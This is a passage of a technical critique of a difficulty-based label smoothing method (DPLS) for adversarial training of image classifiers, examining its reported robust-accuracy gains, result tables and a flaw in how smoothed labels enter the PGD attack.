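On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points, while uniform smoothing raised it by only 0.2, with almost no change in clean accuracy. DPLS also did best on the other three datasets, with TRADES in place of PGD training, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4/255. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which images receive the smoothing. These are single figures with no spread across seeds, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

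On SVHN, the measured gains depended heavily on the test attack. DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under ordinary PGD, a gain of almost 24 points, but the gain under adaptive auto attack was 6.8 points. The results for uniform smoothing differed similarly between the two attacks. Most of the apparent improvement under PGD was therefore resistance to that particular attack.

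DPLS's accuracy also depends on how difficulty is measured. On CIFAR-10, it reached 54.03% with the misclassification record and between 52.73% and 53.38% with three other measures. All four beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. If the measure was chosen using test accuracy, the best figure is slightly inflated.

Lee and colleagues also compared DPLS with other remedies for robust overfitting, in 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. Self-adaptive training, like temporal ensembling, uses running averages of the network's predictions as training targets. Distillation trains the network on another network's predictions. Accuracies are again in per cent.

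| Training | Clean | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 87.19 | 56.44 | 51.80 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94 | 57.52 | 52.94 |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83 | 58.31 | 52.84 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 88.28 | 57.93 | 53.49 |
| DPLS | 86.17 | 58.14 | 53.98 |
| DPLS and weight averaging | 87.14 | 60.07 | 55.91 |

DPLS and distillation differ by only half a point, so their order could easily change with another seed. Weight averaging added 1.9 points to DPLS, almost as much as DPLS added to standard training. The table has no row for weight averaging alone, so it doesn't show how much of the best result depends on DPLS.

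The 51.80% for standard PGD training apparently comes from its best checkpoint. If the other results in the two tables also come from best checkpoints, the tables understate how much these methods help when training runs to the end without early stopping.

DPLS and AWP may partly solve the same problem. These are the CIFAR-10 results for TRADES under adaptive auto attack:

| | Without DPLS | With DPLS |
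|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.08% | 55.19% |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.54% | 56.09% |

DPLS adds 1.1 points on its own but only about half as much on top of AWP. This overlap would make sense if AWP's flatter weights already made it harder to memorise individual images. However, the differences are small, and the AWP figures come from separate runs whose settings may not match exactly.

The training curves also fit the memorisation account. With DPLS, robust accuracy on the hardest training images stayed lower late in training, while robust test accuracy was higher. The method does not reduce the noise in the attack's random start or stopping point. It adds little computation, since recording the difficulty takes at most one forward pass on the clean images.

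But DPLS does change the attack, because PGD maximises the loss for the smoothed labels. Suppose there are two classes, the smoothed label gives 80% to the correct one, and the network gives it 90%. The loss is 0.545. It rises to 0.640 if the network's confidence rises to 95%, and falls to 0.500 if its confidence falls to 80%. The first attack step therefore increases the network's confidence in the correct answer, although an attack should reduce it.

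Using smoothed labels in the attack may have hurt the uniform control more than DPLS. Uniform smoothing softens the labels of easy images, on which the network is usually very confident, while DPLS leaves them nearly unchanged. If the uniform runs also used smoothed labels in the attack, many of their training perturbations may have been weak. Repeating both treatments with the original labels in the attack and the smoothed labels only in the weight update would show how much of the 2-point advantage comes from less memorisation of hard images.
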